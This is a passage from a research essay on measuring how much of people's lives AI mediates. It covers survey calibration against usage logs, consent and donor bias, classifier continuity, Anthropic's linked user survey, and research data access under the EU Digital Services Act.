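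Planted errors and weeks without AI are harder to game, provided organisations don't know when they are coming. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies share their more sensitive figures only with auditors or key officials, which would protect trade secrets and reduce the temptation to make the numbers look good to the public. But outsiders would then have to take the auditors' word for the figures.

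Better measures of control can become bad targets too. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) explores having AI systems work to increase human power, defined as the ability to attain a wide variety of goals. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* warns that formal notions of empowerment may not be suitable for an AI agent to optimise. If an AI system gave someone a remote control for the universe without explaining the buttons, she could in principle bring about almost anything, but she wouldn't know which button to press.

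## Combining the instruments into one series

Researchers who use the mediation share to decide where to look for a loss of control need a figure they can trust from year to year, and no single instrument provides one. Surveys reach people who never use AI but rely on respondents' own estimates of how much they use it. Logs record screen time accurately, but only for people who agree to be tracked. Survey statisticians have an established way to combine the two.

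### Correcting a survey with logs

*Calibration* means surveying many people, logging a random part of them, and using the comparison to adjust the survey. Suppose 10,000 people report spending an average of 30 minutes a day with AI, and researchers also log 1,000 of them. Those 1,000 reported an average of 32 minutes, but their devices recorded 20. Within this group, people who reported ten minutes more than others logged only three minutes more on average, which gives a slope of 0.3. The corrected estimate is:

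logged average + slope × (average report of all 10,000 − average report of the logged 1,000)

20 + 0.3 × (30 − 32) = 19.4 minutes

Most of the correction comes from the logs. The remaining 0.6 minutes adjusts for the logged group having reported slightly more AI use than the whole sample.

The large survey adds surprisingly little precision. Suppose logged times have a standard deviation of 40 minutes, and reports correlate with logs at 0.38, the average that Parry and colleagues found for digital media. The 1,000 logs alone would give a margin of error of 2.5 minutes. Adding the survey reduces it only slightly:

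2.5 × √(1 − 0.38² × (1 − 1,000 ÷ 10,000)) ≈ 2.3 minutes

If a survey answer costs $5 and logging one person costs $100 (invented but plausible prices), this design costs $150,000. Spending the whole budget on logs would pay for 1,500 people and reduce the margin to 2.0 minutes. At these prices, a large survey improves precision only if the correlation is above about 0.43, even when the budget is split optimally between surveys and logs.

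The better reason to pay for the survey is that people who accept a tracker may differ from everyone else, and researchers need answers from everyone else to find out how. Researchers can also ask respondents what part AI played in a recent choice, which no tracker records. If the planned AI questions are added to the American time diary, it could serve as the large survey.

Calibration uses the logs as the true values, so it can make an estimate less accurate if the logs are incomplete. If the tracker misses a quarter of AI use, because people also use AI on work computers or inside other products, the real average is about 26 minutes. The uncorrected estimate of 30 minutes would be closer to that than the corrected estimate of 19.4. Researchers therefore need to ask people in the logged group which devices and services they use that the tracker doesn't cover.

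Some of the people whose app use is logged could also answer survey questions at random times and donate their chat histories. Their answers would show whether they were looking at the app while it was open, and the chats would show which judgements they handed over to the AI. But people drop out with each extra request, and those who remain may be less and less typical.

### Who agrees to share their records

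The estimate of 19.4 minutes is right only if people who refuse logging use AI as much, on average, as people who accept it and give the same survey answers. Inviting people at random doesn't guarantee this, because they choose whether to accept. Suppose a quarter accept, and those who refuse use AI for five minutes less than acceptors with the same answers. The true average is then:

19.4 − 0.75 × 5 ≈ 15.7 minutes

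That error is larger than the margin of error, and logging more people wouldn't reduce it. The trend could still be accurate if the gap and the acceptance rate stayed the same each year, but a privacy scandal could change both.

Acceptance rates vary a great deal with who receives the request:

| Study | Whom researchers asked | How many took part |
|---|---|---|
| *LLMs as Oracles* | 139 qualified users of ChatGPT or Claude | 52 (37%) |
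| *AI-Assisted Submissions* | 2,884 qualified users of ChatGPT | 767 (27%) |
| *AI-Assisted Submissions*, second request | 767 people who had already donated | 425 (55%) |
| Pew Research Center's browsing panel | 1,102 people who already had a tracker | 992 (90%) |

In *LLMs as Oracles*, 52 of the 932 people who started the first survey became donors, which is fewer than 6%. Most of the others were ineligible because they didn't regularly use a chatbot for personal matters or had too few past conversations. The 87 who qualified but didn't finish are a bigger concern, because people with the most private conversations may have been the most likely to drop out.

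Consent rates are highest among people who have already agreed to something similar. When Pew Research Center asked panel members to let Ipsos pass on their individual browsing data, nine in ten agreed, but all of them had already installed the tracker. Ipsos also doesn't invite households to join the tracked panel if they had no internet service when they were recruited, and those households probably use AI less than most.

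*AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* appears to directly test whether donors are typical. Its researchers asked people for their records from Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in studies. Those who agreed had a median of 0.252 ChatGPT conversations a day, and those who didn't had 0.259. Both groups sent a median of 1.18 messages a day.

But the researchers knew how much people used ChatGPT from their donated histories, so this comparison excludes the 2,117 qualified people who did not donate one. The result suggests that a second request does little further harm to the sample, which is encouraging for designs with several stages. It provides no evidence about the effect of the first request, when most people dropped out.

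People who donate their chats because AI harmed them can differ greatly from ordinary users. Moore, Mehta and colleagues (2026) studied 19 such people in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*. Their logs averaged about 20,600 messages per person, including the chatbots' replies, and more than 45% of all the messages showed signs of delusions. These logs are useful for studying how such conversations develop, but adding them to a national sample of donated chats would badly distort any average.

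Researchers could test the first refusal by varying the payment at random. Suppose $20 persuades 25% of people to accept a tracker and $100 persuades 50%. After calibration, those who accept $20 average 19.4 minutes of AI use, and those who accept $100 average 17.4. About half of the $100 group would have accepted $20, so the other half must average about 15.4 minutes. People who refuse even $100 may use AI less still. This test costs more than logging only willing people, but it is one of the few ways to learn about those who are reluctant to share their data.

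### Anthropic's linked survey

An AI company can link survey answers to usage data without asking anyone to install a tracker. Anthropic began surveying a random sample of Claude users in April 2026 and linked their answers to their sessions from mid-May to early June. It sampled up to 20 sessions per person across its chat service, Cowork and Claude Code. It excluded anyone with fewer than five sessions, which left about 9,700 people.

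Twenty sessions give only a rough estimate of how much one person delegates. If someone hands Claude the whole task in half of their sessions, the measured share could easily be anywhere from 28% to 72%. Like random errors in self-reports, this imprecision weakens measured correlations, so the link Anthropic found between delegating more and feeling optimistic about work may be stronger than it appears.

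The survey also leaves out people who don't use Claude at all, and whatever the respondents do with other chatbots. Only 12% of the respondents were women, and 23% were managers, compared with 7% of American workers. Women's share of automated sessions was 7.3 percentage points lower than that of men in similar occupations. In a sample with equal numbers of men and women, the average would be about 2.8 points lower:

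(0.88 − 0.50) × 7.3 ≈ 2.8

Weighting could correct this imbalance, but it can't add people without a Claude account to the sample. Anthropic acknowledges that its respondents don't represent the general population.

The same design could still help pollsters. Anthropic records how many minutes people are active, so it could ask respondents how long they use Claude and publish how their answers compare with the records. With thousands of respondents, it could show whether the errors differ by age or job, which existing comparisons are too small to do well. The results would apply to regular Claude users, who may be better or worse than others at estimating how much time they spend.

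### Keeping the series comparable

A 20-year series will outlast most of today's products, and probably every classifier that researchers now use. Polling organisations can protect the trend by keeping the questions fixed. When they have to change the wording, they can ask a random half of the sample the old question and the other half the new one. If Pew had done this when it replaced "Have you ever used" a chatbot with "Do you ever use" one, it would know how much the change affected its figure.

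Changing a classifier requires a similar overlap. Suppose the old classifier labels 20% of a year's messages as requests for a decision, and the new one labels 25% of the same messages that way. The next year, the new classifier gives 27%. Researchers can join the two series in either of these ways:

- If they assume that the classifiers differ by a constant ratio, the new figure on the old scale is 20 × 27 ÷ 25 = 21.6%.
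- If they assume a constant difference, it is 27 − 5 = 22%.

The choice hardly matters after one change, but errors in the joins build up. If each join has a margin of error of one point and the errors are independent, ten changes give a margin of about 3.2 points, which could hide a slow trend. Researchers could limit this error by keeping a fixed collection of human-labelled conversations and running every new classifier on it. They would also have to add new conversations each year, because people will ask agents in 2036 to do things that nobody asked chatbots to do in 2026.

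People need to check what the classifier rejects as well as what it accepts. In the study of Prolific workers, a classifier flagged 73 submissions for AI use, which the instructions visibly prohibited. The researchers confirmed 61, so about one flag in six was wrong. They couldn't estimate how many cases the classifier had missed, because they reviewed only the submissions it had flagged.

Following the same people also makes smaller changes detectable. With 1,000 new people in the logged group each year, average use would have to change by about 3.5 minutes to be statistically significant. If the same 1,000 took part both times and their use in the two years had a correlation of 0.7, a change of 1.9 minutes would be enough. However, Pew Research Center's panel shrank from 1,254 people to 900 in 16 months, partly because of the new consent request. Replacing perhaps a quarter of the group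 each year would keep most of the benefit without leaving only the most patient participants.

The definition of AI is the hardest thing to keep fixed. Product names are a poor basis for it, because companies rename products and add features to them. Researchers could instead group products by function, such as ranking posts or summarising sources, and keep the functions fixed while updating the list of products under each one every year. A search page that gains a summary would then move into another category, regardless of its name.

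### Consent and other people's secrets

Linking records is most useful when it reveals what people wouldn't volunteer, which makes consent difficult. The researchers who asked Prolific workers for their records didn't tell them they had chosen people who had already donated ChatGPT histories. The new consent form didn't specifically mention linking the two. It said the researchers "may also use a coded identifier to connect your responses to prior research ...". A university ethics board approved the study.

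Such wording can reduce bias. If the form had explained the comparison, workers who had used ChatGPT to answer studies would have had a reason to refuse, and the measured rate would have been too low. But a series that runs for decades depends on people's willingness to keep taking part, and some may feel tricked when they read the results. It would be safer to describe the linkage plainly and use the payment experiment to estimate the bias from refusals.

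Donors can't consent for everyone they write about. If the woman who quarrelled with her brother donates her chats, researchers receive his side of the family's troubles as well as hers. Removing his name offers little protection, since she has only one brother and the researchers may know who she is.

Sharing only labels, as the donors for *LLMs as Oracles* did, keeps researchers from reading about people like the brother, but if the classifier runs on a company's server, the conversations still have to go there. A small model on the donor's own computer would avoid that. It might make more mistakes than a large one, though, so researchers would first have to test it against human labels, using conversations from people willing to share the full text.

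People may also misjudge who can already read their chats. Constantin (2026), in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations*, reports that OpenAI pays contractors to read users' chats, and that Europe's top court ruled in 2025 that the company collecting the data must inform users. By that reasoning, researchers who collect chat histories themselves would have to inform the donors. Such news could make people less willing to donate their chats, or change what they type.

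### What researchers can obtain from companies

Data donation would matter less if researchers could get records directly from AI companies, but voluntary access can end without warning. Twitter, now X, withdrew free access for academic researchers in 2023, and Meta closed CrowdTangle, a widely used research tool, the following year (Boutopoulou, 2026, *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*). OpenAI and Anthropic could stop publishing their usage figures just as easily.

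The European Union's Digital Services Act gives researchers a legal route, and since August 2026 it has covered at least part of ChatGPT. The European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* reports that ChatGPT declared more than 45 million monthly EU users, the threshold for the Act's strictest rules. The Commission designated it as a very large online search engine, and those rules will apply to it by January 2027. Bruns (2026) reports in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act*, based on a talk by Katrin Weller, that the law has no separate category for very large AI platforms.

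Whether the law covers ordinary chats is unsettled. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, note that the 159.1 million people in the EU who use ChatGPT's search function are only part of its users there. The designation doesn't appear to separate search from chat, and they suggest that chat could count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI has to assess, though this is untested. Separating the two would be awkward in practice because, as Olaizola Rosenblat (2026) explains in *ChatGPT, Roblox Face Tough EU Rules. Implementation Is the Hard Part*, ChatGPT now decides by itself when to search the web, so one conversation could contain both.

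The law gives researchers two routes to data. Article 40(12) covers data on a service's public interface, which is useful for studying social media posts but probably not private chats. Article 40(4) covers non-public data. The Weizenbaum Institute gives the example of personalised recommendation histories, which would show which posts a feed had selected for someone. The law may therefore be more useful for measuring feeds than chatbots, and feeds take up far more of people's time.

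Under Article 40(4), researchers must belong to a research institution, have no commercial interest, meet strict security standards and study a *systemic risk*, such as harm to elections, fundamental rights or mental well-being. A general study of how much of life AI mediates might not qualify, but one on how often people ask ChatGPT whom to vote for would have a better chance. Researchers must also apply separately for each service. The only search engines on the list are Google, Bing and ChatGPT, so researchers couldn't use this route to request records of Claude conversations.

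So far the route has produced no data. *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (Brandstätter, 2026) reports almost 50 requests by May 2026, and Bruns noted in mid-September that regulators had approved none. The non-profit AlgorithmWatch has asked Google how many people still visit websites after a search and how many stop at the AI summary. Another team applied for TikTok data on the day the application portal opened, in October 2025. Nearly four months later, it was told that its application had failed five of the seven criteria, although two of its members had taken part in a pilot of the process (DSA Observatory, *If at first you don't succeed*, 2026).

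If data requests begin to succeed, researchers could start by asking for monthly totals of messages and active users in each country. These totals would show growth, which the percentages OpenAI publishes can't, without exposing anyone's conversations. Researchers have also asked for the results of experiments that online platforms run on their own features. These could show what people do when an AI feature is missing, which surveys and logs of ordinary use can't.
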